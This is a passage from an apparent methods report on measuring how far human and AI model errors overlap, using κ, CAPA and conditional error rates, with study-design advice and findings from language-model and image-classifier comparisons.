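The first term covers matches on the correct answer. The second covers matches on a wrong one, with the same assumption as the guessing baseline that all wrong options are equally likely. As with κ,

CAPA = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance).

Comparing probabilities rather than top answers matters when a model is unsure. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The models are almost identical, but their top answers differ. CAPA's observed agreement for this item is 0.50. If the probabilities were instead 0.99 and 0.01 for one model and 0.51 and 0.49 for the other, their top answers would match, and the observed agreement would be 0.51. An unsure model therefore has a CAPA below 1 even with an exact copy of itself.

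A person usually gives one answer and no probabilities, so Goel and colleagues assign a probability of 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others. Observed agreement is then the share of items on which both respondents give the same answer, and the average probabilities become accuracies. If the items also have only two options, CAPA equals error consistency. In a check on a model's output, the model's chosen option should also get a probability of 1 and the others 0, because the person's answer is compared with the answer the model actually gives.

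In the running example, with four options per item, the two parties give the same answer on 759 + 40 = 799 items. Observed agreement is 0.799, and chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.727, so CAPA is 0.26. The next table varies only the number of shared wrong answers:

| Joint errors with the same wrong answer | κ | CAPA | Model's errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 59 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0% |
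| 40 of 59 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 40% |
| 59 of 59 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 59% |

CAPA rises as the two parties share more wrong answers, but it is still 0.12 when they share none, because they are right on the same items more often than chance predicts. Their unequal accuracies also limit it, here to a maximum of 0.63. CAPA therefore cannot replace the count of shared wrong answers.

A reader can often recover that count from published figures. κ and the two accuracies give the share of items that both parties get right, 0.759. A CAPA computed from single answers, together with the accuracies and the number of options, gives the share on which they answer identically, 0.799. The difference, 0.040, is the share of all items on which both give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers does not reveal the model's error.

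### What the measures have found between models

Most large studies that distinguish among wrong answers have compared models with other models. They show how the measures behave on real data, but not how often a person would give the same wrong answer as a model.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated the same-wrong-answer rate for every pair of models in two public collections of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models that had answered 14,042 four-option questions, the average rate was 60%, compared with a baseline of one third. Among 349 models that had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, it was 42%, compared with a baseline of 13%. The two averages are similar when expressed as a share of the distance from the baseline to complete agreement, at 0.40 and 0.34. Same-wrong-answer rates from tests with different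 numbers of options should not be compared without this adjustment.

Pairs of models agreed more on their errors when both came from the same company or when both were accurate. But Text-unicorn from Google and Palmyra X V3 from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

They also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for another. The model supplying the key, the judge, marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. In the running example, 40 errors get through for the same reason.

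Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups on both question sets. If that pattern holds, replacing a checking model with a more accurate one could reduce its mistakes overall but increase the number it shares with the model it checks.

How much of this overlap is attributed to the models rather than the questions depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two collections that Kim and colleagues had used, with a baseline that gives every answer option its own difficulty, to account for wrong options that all models are more likely to choose. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the baseline predicted. Goel and colleagues,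 however, had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major explanation for their trend.

The new baseline also has a weakness. It estimates difficulty from the answers of the models under study, so a mistake that they all share makes a question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement among those models was close to zero, and it grew as they added other companies' models. The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal for claims about why models agree, but it does not change how many wrong answers two models share.

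Newer models have replaced those in the two 2025 studies. In 2026, Ding compared GPT-4.1, itself an older model, with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ding sampled each model repeatedly and took its most frequent answer.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Joint errors | Same wrong answer | Rate | Permutation baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
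| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

Ding rejected the flat baseline of one third because the models favor certain positions, and used a label permutation instead. The permutation keeps each model's wrong letters but shuffles which questions they belong to. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how often the two models would match if they shared only their preferences for letters. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles with at least as many matches as the real data. As with misclassification agreement, a simple shuffle can pair a question with its own correct letter, so shuffling only among questions with the same correct letter is safer.

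The counts are very small, so 10 matches out of 15 for Haiku are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 85%. Errors in the answer key can also inflate the result, because two models that both give the right answer will then appear to share a wrong one. All four models missed the same six of the 46 questions, and on at least one of these they all gave the same answer, which conflicted with the key.

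The shared wrong answers were also stable. On average, GPT-4.1 repeated them in about 85% of its samples and the Claude models in about 78%, so asking any one of these models the same question several times would rarely have exposed the error.

Letter preferences don't always explain much. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options across 24 models and found that a shared pattern in their errors followed the letters rather than the questions. But the pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and without it only a smaller excess remained. Rotating the options is an easy way to check whether a result depends on such a preference.

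Tieman and Markou (September 2026) used a stricter baseline in a larger study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they took the items that at least one model got wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. In the running example this would be 40 out of 241 items, or 17%. They estimated chance agreement for the pair from how often the other 36 models converged on the same wrong answer to each question. Agreement still exceeded chance by about 0.09 to 0.17 on average, depending on how similar the two models' writing was. This baseline allows for tempting wrong options but not for questions that are hard for everyone, so shared difficulty may account for some of the excess.

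Majority voting can be less accurate when models choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

### Which measure suits which check

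The right figure depends on what happens when the two answers differ, and on what data are available.

| Situation | Figure to use | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The person answers blind and a third party settles every difference | Joint errors with the same wrong answer, as a share of the model's errors | Both parties' answers to the same items |
| The person answers blind and their answer replaces the model's | Conditional error rate, plus the correct answers that the person spoils | Right/wrong scores on the same items |
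| Each item has only two possible answers | Conditional error rate | Right/wrong scores on the same items |
| The person sees the model's answer and accepts or rejects it | Escape rate | The reviewer's actual decisions |
| A team is comparing many pairs of models as possible cross-checks | CAPA, then the count of shared wrong answers for the best pairs | Answers, or probabilities if available |
| The person and the model have judged different items | Class-level error similarity, as a guide to what to test | Correct and chosen category for each error |

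Misclassification agreement is most useful for testing whether two parties confuse the same categories more than a shared preference for one wrong answer would explain. All of these figures require an answer key, and all except the escape rate can be calculated when each person has answered each item once, without help.

### Free-text answers

When answers are free text, someone has to decide whether two wrong answers are the same. "Forty days" and "40 days" obviously are, but it is less clear whether two summaries share an error if they misstate the same contract clause in different ways. A strict rule treats different wordings as different answers and so underestimates how many errors escape the check, while a loose rule overestimates the number. For a blind check with referral, the best rule is the one the check will use, which counts two answers as matching if whoever compares them would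 let the item pass.

Rules for deciding whether two wrong answers are the same have to fit the kind of answer. Tieman and Markou used separate rules for multiple-choice, numerical and other short answers. In *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, Madhyastha (2025) scored mathematical answers by whether the numbers were equivalent, and found that the overlap in errors varied substantially with the task and the pair of models.

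Free-text questions have no list of wrong options, so the guessing baseline also has to change. Goel and colleagues suggest treating chance agreement on a wrong answer as zero, so that total chance agreement is the product of the two accuracies. In the running example, chance agreement would be 0.72 and CAPA would be 0.28. But some wrong answers, such as the result of forgetting to convert units, are much more likely than others. Jo and colleagues consider finding a suitable baseline an open problem.

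Results from multiple-choice tests may not apply to questions without options. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, asked a set of models multiple-choice science questions again without the options. All the models then failed on the same 12.7% of the questions, an overlap Chen attributes to the format rather than the subject. With options, a model can reach the right answer by elimination or luck, which can hide a gap in knowledge that all the models share.

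Chen needed a panel of five language models to grade the free-text answers. A model used as a grader can share mistakes with the models it grades, which is the problem under study. When Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key, each judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after accounting for accuracy. Giving the grader a reference answer makes it rely less on its own knowledge, and people can check its decisions on a sample of the joint errors.

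To compare errors in long documents, the evaluator needs to treat each statement or field as a separate item. A report with 30 factual statements may contain one error that both the person and the model made and another that only the model made, so a single score for the whole report would hide the overlap. The same counts apply to these smaller items, although statements from one report are not independent evidence.

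## Designing a comparison that can be trusted

A conditional error rate holds for the items, people and model runs that produced it. If the test items are harder than the real ones, or the people had less time than real checkers have, a correctly calculated rate can still be useless for planning a check.

### Choosing the items

The simplest method is to draw items at random from the real work, such as last month's contracts or scans. This is often impractical because the errors of interest are too rare. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, describe this problem in breast screening, where a computer tool marks suspicious areas on X-rays for a human reader. Fewer than 1% of the people screened have cancer, so trial organisers include far more cancers than a reader would normally see.

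Even among the cancers, the mix of easy and difficult cases affects the result. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical figures that they consider realistic in size:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Tool misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the tool has missed it | 18% | 90% |
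| Reader misses it when the tool has marked it | 14% | 40% |

The reader would miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in practice. The difference is larger for the cancers the tool misses, which are the ones that matter for checking. The reader would also miss 61% of these in the trial but 46% in practice, although neither the reader nor the tool has changed. These are escape rates because the reader in this example sees the tool's marks, but the mix of items affects a conditional error rate in the same way.

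An evaluator who records the class of each item can correct for this by weighting each class by how often it occurs in real work. The correction assumes that people perform equally well on a given class whatever the mix of classes. Strigini and colleagues warn that this may be false, because a large change in how often cancers appear may change how often readers miss them.

The person and the model also need the same information and the same possible answers. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people chose among 16 categories while the classifiers had been trained on 1,000 finer ones, so the researchers combined the classifiers' probabilities into the same 16. Otherwise a classifier could have been marked wrong for confusing two breeds of dog, a mistake that people who could only answer "dog" could not make.

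### Choosing the people

If one person will check each item, the comparison should use individual people's answers rather than majority votes, which give a different result. If each person has a 40% chance of being wrong on each item the model misses, a single checker would share 40% of the model's errors, but a majority of nine people answering independently would share only 27%. If each person's chance were 60%, the majority would share 73%. Voting reduces occasional slips and amplifies mistakes that most people make. It belongs in the comparison only if the real check also uses a vote, with the same number of voters.

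The people in the comparison should be as skilled as the real checkers. Adjusting for overall accuracy doesn't make students a substitute for radiologists, because skill may help more with some kinds of item than with others. If the real checkers vary in ability, the sample should vary in the same way, and the evaluator should report each person's results as well as the average.

Participants should have the same time and tools as the people they stand in for. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for a fifth of a second, which suits a study of rapid visual recognition. Someone who checks contracts can reread a clause or look up a definition, and a comparison that prevents this will overestimate how many errors the checker shares with the model. The reverse mistake is to give participants ten minutes per item when real checkers have one. Participants should also answer without seeing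 the model's output.

Each person should see the items in a different random order, as Geirhos and colleagues recommend. People may tire and make more mistakes towards the end of a session. If everyone sees the same items last, they will tend to miss the same ones, and the human-human baseline will be too high because of fatigue.

### Running the model more than once

A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose a model always misses 60 of 1,000 items and misses each of another 80 half the time. Each run contains about 100 errors, but two runs share only about 80 of them, and the κ between the runs is 0.78. In a single run, the model therefore correctly answers about 40 items that it will sometimes get wrong in use.

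When a model is asked the same question again, its wrong answers are more likely to change than its right ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 language models to judge how pairs of sentences relate, then asked again with the answer options in a different order. Across three tasks, the answers that changed were 1.6 to 5.4 times as likely as the average answer to have been wrong the first time. The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the new order and how much from ordinary variation between runs. Two runs with almost the same accuracy may therefore contain noticeably different errors.

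The evaluator should run the model several times with the settings it will have in use, make a two-by-two table for each pairing of a run with a person, and average the counts. Using only the model's most frequent answer would hide its occasional errors, so that is appropriate only if the finished product will also use the most frequent answer. More runs give a better estimate of how often the model misses each item, but they don't make up for having too few items.

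### Measuring the human-human baseline

A κ of 0.30 between a person and a model is hard to interpret without knowing the κ between two people on the same items. If that is also 0.30, and the accuracies are similar, the model's errors overlap with a person's about as much as another person's do. If it is 0.60, the model's errors overlap with a person's less than another person's do.

The baseline has to come from the same items under the same conditions, because κ depends on the mix of items. At least two people therefore have to answer every item in the test, or in a randomly chosen part of it. The evaluator calculates κ for every pair of people and compares the average with the average κ between the model and each person. Ten people form 45 pairs, but each person belongs to nine of them, so treating the 45 values as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow. Resampling people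 is safer than resampling pairs.

It also helps to calculate the conditional error rate between people, which is the share of one person's errors that another also makes, as a baseline when planning a check. If a checker makes 59% of the model's errors but 35% of a colleague's, the colleague's errors are easier for that checker to catch. Accuracy differences distort κ but do not affect this comparison in the same way. A model that does no worse than the baseline isn't necessarily easy to check, though, because people with the same training may share many errors, which would make both figures high.

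### How many items are enough

Klein and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for κ by bootstrapping, which means resampling the items that the two parties have already answered. With 1,000 items, the steps are:

1. Draw 1,000 items at random from the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. Keep the person's and the model's scores for each item together.
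2. Calculate κ for this new set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

In the running example, where κ is 0.30, the interval is roughly 0.23 to 0.37. If the items are statements taken from longer reports, the evaluator should draw whole reports instead of single statements. If the final score is an average over several conditions, the evaluator should redo the whole calculation in each repetition, as Klein and colleagues do.

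The bootstrap works poorly when there are very few errors. If the model made only two errors, about 14% of the resampled sets will contain neither, and κ in those sets will be 0 whatever the person did. Klein and colleagues found that this makes the estimates too low when there are few items and accuracy is very high or very low. Geirhos and colleagues also warn against Cohen's original confidence interval for κ, which some studies still use even though later work showed it was wrong.

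Klein and colleagues test whether two parties with independent errors could have produced the observed κ. Because the true accuracies are uncertain, the test draws a plausible accuracy for each party from a distribution based on its right and wrong answers. It then simulates independent scores at those accuracies and calculates κ. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated κ values at least as far from zero as the observed one. With 160 items, the number in some of Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, two equally accurate parties with independent errors would have a κ outside about ±0.15 one time in 20.

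A statistically significant overlap in errors is rarely informative for a checker, since some overlap is likely whenever items differ in difficulty. A result that isn't significant may mean there were too few errors to detect an overlap. If the person shares four of the model's ten errors, their true error rate on items the model gets wrong could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

To find out how many items a study needs, Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of equally accurate parties with a true κ of 0.5. Even with 400 items, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide. That is roughly the size of the difference between people and machines that researchers were trying to measure. They recommend at least 1,000 items per party, an accuracy of about 75% and no more than 90%. The standard large-sample formula for kappa shows why accuracy matters:

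| Accuracy of both parties | Width of interval, 400 items | Width of interval, 1,000 items | Items needed for a width of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 290 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 380 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 800 |
| 98% | 0.61 | 0.38 | 3,700 |

These widths are approximate, particularly at 98% accuracy, where each party makes only eight errors on 400 items.

Klein and colleagues also recommend items on which people are right half the time, so that κ can be read as a rate of copying. This seems to conflict with their advice to aim for 75%. They recommend 75% because it avoids the problems of very high accuracy while keeping participants motivated. It does not improve precision, since the intervals in the table are slightly narrower at 50%. When items have only two options, however, people could score 50% by guessing, and many of their errors would then be random. An accuracy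 of 50% is therefore better suited to items with many options and to studies of whether people and models use similar strategies.

Neither target fits a check on real work in which the model is wrong on 2% of items. Selecting hard items until accuracy falls to 75% would give a precise κ, but for a mix of items unlike the real work. The precision of the conditional error rate depends mainly on the number of model errors. In the running example, the person shares 59 of the model's 100 errors, and the 95% interval is about 49% to 68%. If 1,000 items contained only 20 model errors and the person shared 12 of them, the interval would be about 39% to 78%.

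One solution is to run the model on many more items than people have to answer. Suppose the model answers 5,000 items that have an answer key and misses 100. People then answer those 100 items, mixed with a random 400 of the 4,900 that the model got right. Say a person is wrong on 40 of the 100 items the model missed and on 72 of the other 400. The conditional error rate, which is the person's error rate on the items the model missed, is 40% and needs no weighting. To calculate κ, however, each of the 400 items has to count 12.25 times, because they stand in for 4,900. This gives a κ of 0.04. Without the weights it would be 0.21, because model errors make up 20% of the items people saw but only 2% of the full set.

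This design reduces the number of human answers needed from 5,000 to 500, although it still needs an answer key for all 5,000 items. It also gives people a higher proportion of difficult items than usual, which may make them more careful or more tired. To test for this, researchers can give some participants the natural mix and compare their error rate on ordinary items with that of the other participants.

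### Shared difficulty

A precise κ can still be misleading about why errors overlap. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and the person and the model are each wrong on 5% of the easy items and 45% of the hard ones. Within each half, their errors are independent.

| | Easy half | Hard half | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Person wrong | 5% | 45% | 25% |
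| Both wrong | 0.25% | 20.25% | 10.25% |
| Conditional error rate | 5% | 45% | 41% |
| κ | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

Multiplying the overall error rates gives an expected 6.25% of items on which both are wrong, but both are actually wrong on 10.25%. The κ of 0.21 comes entirely from mixing easy and hard items.

#### Where the covariance comes from

The covariance formula from software reliability explains the difference. The model's chance of error on item x is m(x), and the person's is h(x). These functions are their difficulty profiles. If their errors on any given item are independent, the joint error rate is the average of m(x)h(x) over all items.

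Let m and h be the average error rates. Write m(x) as m + u(x) and h(x) as h + v(x), where u(x) and v(x) show how much harder or easier the item is than average. Then

m(x)h(x) = mh + m·v(x) + h·u(x) + u(x)v(x).

Both u(x) and v(x) average zero over all the items, so the two middle terms disappear when the expression is averaged. This leaves

joint error rate = mh + average of u(x)v(x) = mh + Cov(m(x), h(x)).

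In the example, u(x) and v(x) are both −0.20 on easy items and both +0.20 on hard ones. Their product is 0.04 in either case, so the joint error rate is 0.0625 + 0.04 = 0.1025. Dividing the general formula by m gives the conditional error rate:

conditional error rate = h + Cov(m(x), h(x))/m = 0.25 + 0.04/0.25 = 0.41.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied programs written separately by people from the same population of programmers. These programs share a difficulty profile, so the covariance between their profiles is the variance of difficulty. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only in the unlikely case that every input is equally difficult, so only then do the programs fail independently. Littlewood and Miller's extension in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* is better suited to comparing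 a person with a model, because it allows the two to have different profiles.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result by noting that once one program has failed on an unknown input, that input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. The effect can be very large when failures are rare. In their invented example, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the rest have failure rates from 10% to 70%. The average failure rate is 0.58%, so multiplying the average rates for two programs gives a joint failure rate of 0.0034%. The correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. If one program fails, the chance that the other also fails is 64%.

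#### Stratified κ

An evaluator can remove much of the effect of shared difficulty by sorting the items into groups of similar difficulty, or strata. Expected agreement is then calculated separately in each stratum and averaged according to the number of items. Substituting this average into the usual formula gives a stratified κ:

stratified κ = (observed agreement − average expected agreement within strata)/(1 − average expected agreement within strata).

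In the example, observed agreement is 0.905 on the easy half and 0.505 on the hard half, or 0.705 overall. Expected agreement equals observed agreement within each half, so the stratified κ is 0. The ordinary κ is 0.21 because it compares 0.705 with an expected agreement of 0.625, which is calculated without accounting for difficulty.

If strata are too broad, differences in difficulty within them still inflate the measured agreement. If the hard half contained equal numbers of items with error rates of 25% and 65%, κ within that half would be 0.16 even if errors were independent on every item. Strigini and colleagues raise the same problem in breast screening, where a class of cancers that seems uniform may include easier cases that both the reader and the tool catch and harder ones that both miss.

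Difficulty estimates should come from people and models outside the comparison. Otherwise, as with the baseline of Jo and colleagues, shared mistakes would make items look hard. Even outside estimates can hide a common misconception, because items that depend on a widely believed false rule will end up in the hard stratum. A stratified κ near zero therefore shows that the pair's mistakes overlap little beyond what the difficulty estimates explain, but a shared misconception may be part of what made the items difficult.

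#### Evidence that difficulty matters

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared 11 very different vision models on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They called a picture "trivial" if at most one model got it wrong and "impossible" if at most one got it right. 46.0% of the pictures were trivial and 11.5% were impossible, so only the remaining 42.5% were of much use for finding differences between the models.

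In a separate comparison of closely related networks, κ stayed around 0.7 when the architecture or training method changed. When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible pictures, κ fell sharply and was close to zero for many pairs. They concluded that the range of difficulty in the pictures had hidden real differences between models.

However, the selection itself causes part of this fall, because removing pictures on which all the models agree necessarily removes agreement between any two of them. With only two models, removing every shared success and every shared failure would leave only disagreements. The effect is weaker with 11 or 13 models, but using a separate set of models to choose the pictures would be a cleaner test.

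When Meding and colleagues showed people one trivial and one impossible picture, people correctly chose the one that was easier for a neural network 81% of the time. Impossible pictures more often contained several kinds of object or showed an object in an unusual way. These results suggest that people and models find some of the same things difficult. But people can recognise that a picture will confuse a model without being confused by it themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the models' errors people would share.

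Li and colleagues found similar clusters of errors among 32 language models. On three sets of 1,000 items, all 32 models disagreed with the answer key on 38, 8 and 4 items. If their errors had been independent, even one such item would have been unlikely. By one standard calculation, the 32 models provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Li and colleagues point out that differences in item difficulty could produce these clusters, so the counts do not show that the models share a particular misconception.

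#### Why the cause matters less to a checker

A person who checks the model in the easy-and-hard example would also make 41% of its errors, even though the stratified κ is 0. An evaluator who wants to know what share of the model's errors a checker will miss should therefore use the unstratified conditional error rate.

The cause of the shared errors matters when deciding how to improve the check. In the example, 90% of the model's errors are on hard items. If errors on those items are independent, a second checker of the same ability would catch 55% of the errors the first one missed, so it makes sense to concentrate extra checking on the hard half of the items. If everyone holds the same false belief, another checker with the same training would add little. It would help more to correct that belief or use a method that doesn't depend on it.

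### Faulty answer keys

Errors in the answer key can make a person's and a model's mistakes appear to overlap more than they do. Suppose there are 980 items with correct keys. The model is wrong on 30, the person on 100, and both on 3. The person is wrong on 10% of the items the model gets wrong, about the same as their overall error rate, so κ is about 0. Now add 20 items that both answer correctly but whose keys are wrong. The evaluator will count all 20 as joint errors.

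| | Sound items only | With 20 faulty keys |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 980 | 1,000 |
| Model marked wrong | 30 | 50 |
| Person marked wrong | 100 | 120 |
| Both marked wrong | 3 | 23 |
| Apparent conditional error rate | 10% | 46% |
| Apparent κ | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Only 2% of the keys are faulty, but they account for 20 of the 23 apparent joint errors. The problem gets worse as models improve, because real errors become rarer while the faults in the key remain. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. For a model with a true error rate of 2%, faults on that scale could easily outnumber real errors. However, Meding and colleagues found that faulty labels sharpened the division between trivial and impossible pictures but did not cause it.

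Some items have no single correct answer. In Li and colleagues' main tasks, the answer key was the most common of 100 human labels. If 51 people chose one label and 49 chose another, a model that gave the second would be marked wrong despite agreeing with almost half the people. When they compared the models with the full distribution of human labels, their measure of how similarly the models deviated from the reference fell by about half on each task.

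The number of labels per item also mattered. When the reference was based on all 100, the 32 models' answers were as diverse as those of about 4.2 to 6.5 independent people, depending on the task. When it was based on only five, the figure fell to between 3.4 and 4.4. An inaccurate reference shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

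#### Auditing the joint errors

The joint errors are the best place to start looking for faulty keys, particularly those where the person and the model gave the same answer. In the example, they would have given the same answer on at least 20 of the 23 joint errors. A very high same-wrong-answer rate is therefore a reason to check the key before concluding that they share a misconception.

Checking only the joint errors is not enough. A faulty key can also mark the model wrong and the person right, if the person made the same mistake as whoever wrote the key. Since the conditional error rate is a share of the model's errors, the evaluator should audit all of those if possible. In the example, that means 50 items. An audit can work as follows:

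1. Mix the model's apparent errors with a random sample of other items, including some that both parties apparently got right.
2. Have at least two qualified people who did not take part in the test examine each item. Hide the existing key and don't reveal which answers came from the person or the model.
3. Let the auditors use stronger evidence than the participants had, such as the source document, a calculation or a later medical result.
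4. Classify each key as correct, wrong or ambiguous, using rules written before the audit began.
5. Correct the wrong keys, score both parties again and report the results before and after the changes. Report the ambiguous items separately, so that readers can see how much the result depends on them.

The sample of apparently correct answers is needed because a key can also hide joint errors. If the person, the model and whoever wrote the key all believe the same false rule, the test will mark their shared mistake as correct. This is most likely when the key comes from people with the same training as the checkers, or from another model. The auditor must check these answers against stronger evidence than their own judgement, since they may believe the false rule too.

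If an audit would be too expensive, the evaluator can still show how much faulty keys might matter. In the example, if the evaluator estimated that up to 20 keys were wrong and assumed that every fault produced a false joint error, they would report a conditional error rate of between 10% and 46%. Auditing 50 items would usually be worth the expense to avoid making a decision with that much uncertainty.

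## What experiments on image recognition found

Much of the evidence about error consistency still comes from comparisons between people and image classifiers.

### The 2020 experiment

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs. These networks, then the standard image classifiers, detect small patterns in a picture and combine them into larger ones. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

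The experiments used ordinary photographs and three kinds of altered picture. Silhouettes showed an object filled in with black, edge images looked like line drawings, and cue-conflict images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks both got about 96% of the photographs right, which left few errors to compare, so most of the evidence comes from the altered pictures. Ten people classified each altered set, but only two classified the photographs.

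The comparison also included CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the visual system of primates. It has recurrent connections, which pass a signal through the same stage of processing more than once. These are the results for the 1,280 cue-conflict images:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.068 |
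| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made almost the same errors as ResNet-50, even though it was designed to resemble the primate visual system. Every κ between CORnet-S and a person was lower than every κ between two people.

Cue-conflict images are a questionable basis for conclusions about strategy. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out that many of them show neither the shape nor the texture clearly, so both people and models have trouble recognising them. Some of the errors may therefore be guesses. But κ between people and networks was also close to zero on the line drawings, which contain no misleading texture.

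Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet mostly did not make more human-like errors. ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation in κ on the cue-conflict images and the line drawings. It explained about 25% on silhouettes, where the more accurate networks had a higher κ with people. Some of that increase may occur because the maximum possible κ rises as a network's accuracy approaches that of people. People recognised 75% of the silhouettes and the networks 54% on average, which limits κ to about 0.56. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks had a lower κ with people, but that result is based on only two people and very few errors.

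The networks agreed with one another more than people did on all three sets of altered pictures. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different designs and very different numbers of layers. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that combining several such networks would help less than one might hope. A second network would also have been a worse check on the first than a person, because it made more errors than a person did and shared more of them with the first network.

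### Models trained on more data

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 kinds of altered picture in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people, including new answers for 12 kinds of distortion that an earlier study had covered. That study had shown different pictures to different people, so its data could be used to calculate average accuracies but not to compare answers item by item.

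The models' training sets ranged from about a million pictures to about a billion. The best models now matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the 17 test sets, but their errors still overlapped less with people's errors than people's errors did with one another's.

How far the models had closed this gap depended on the type of picture. People were more accurate than the models on five sets: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures. On these sets, more accurate models had a higher κ with people, and models trained on a lot of data came closest to closing the gap. On the sketches, a few of these models had a higher κ with people than with standard networks. On the other 12 sets, which included rotated, noisy and low-contrast pictures, models were more accurate than people, and further gains in accuracy did not make their errors more human-like.

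The cap on κ may explain part of this split. As a model improves, the cap rises until the model is as accurate as people, then falls as the model moves further ahead. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best vision models now match or outperform people on new kinds of distortion too, so the second case is becoming more common.

Training on more data alone did not always make models' errors more human-like. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures, was much more accurate than people but had a low κ with them. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures paired with text, was among the closest to people. The researchers could not reproduce CLIP's advantages by training a standard network on CLIP's labels or by using CLIP's training method on a standard network.

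The researchers suspected that models make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same pictures. To test this, they compared two networks with different designs trained on the same pictures, and then two networks with the same design trained on different pictures. In the second pair, one network was trained on ImageNet pictures redrawn in the style of paintings.

| κ between two networks | Sketches | Painting-style pictures | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
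|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different designs, same training pictures | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Same design, different training pictures | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Changing the training pictures reduced the overlap in mistakes much more than changing the model's design, except on silhouettes. This suggests that checking one model with another of a different design provides little protection against shared mistakes if both have learned from similar data.

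### Rankings of models

The 2021 data became the model-vs-human benchmark. Brain-Score, a platform that ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain, also uses the data in its tests of behaviour. For each condition, it divides a model's κ with people by the κ between people, so a score of 1 means the model's errors are as consistent with people's as people's are with each other's.

The two benchmarks can give the same model different results. Brain-Score adds a grey border to each picture to standardise its apparent size, and Wolff and colleagues note that this effectively shrinks the picture and changes the model's errors. A model can also rank high overall on Brain-Score without making human-like errors. CORnet-S ranked first at the time of the 2020 experiment, mainly because it predicted brain recordings well.

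In 2025, Klein and colleagues reanalysed both benchmarks to find out which differences were larger than the statistical noise. For model-vs-human, they resampled the answers 10,000 times and recalculated the ranking each time. People's errors still clearly overlapped more with other people's than with any model's. But many of the differences between models were no larger than the noise, and every model's 95% confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

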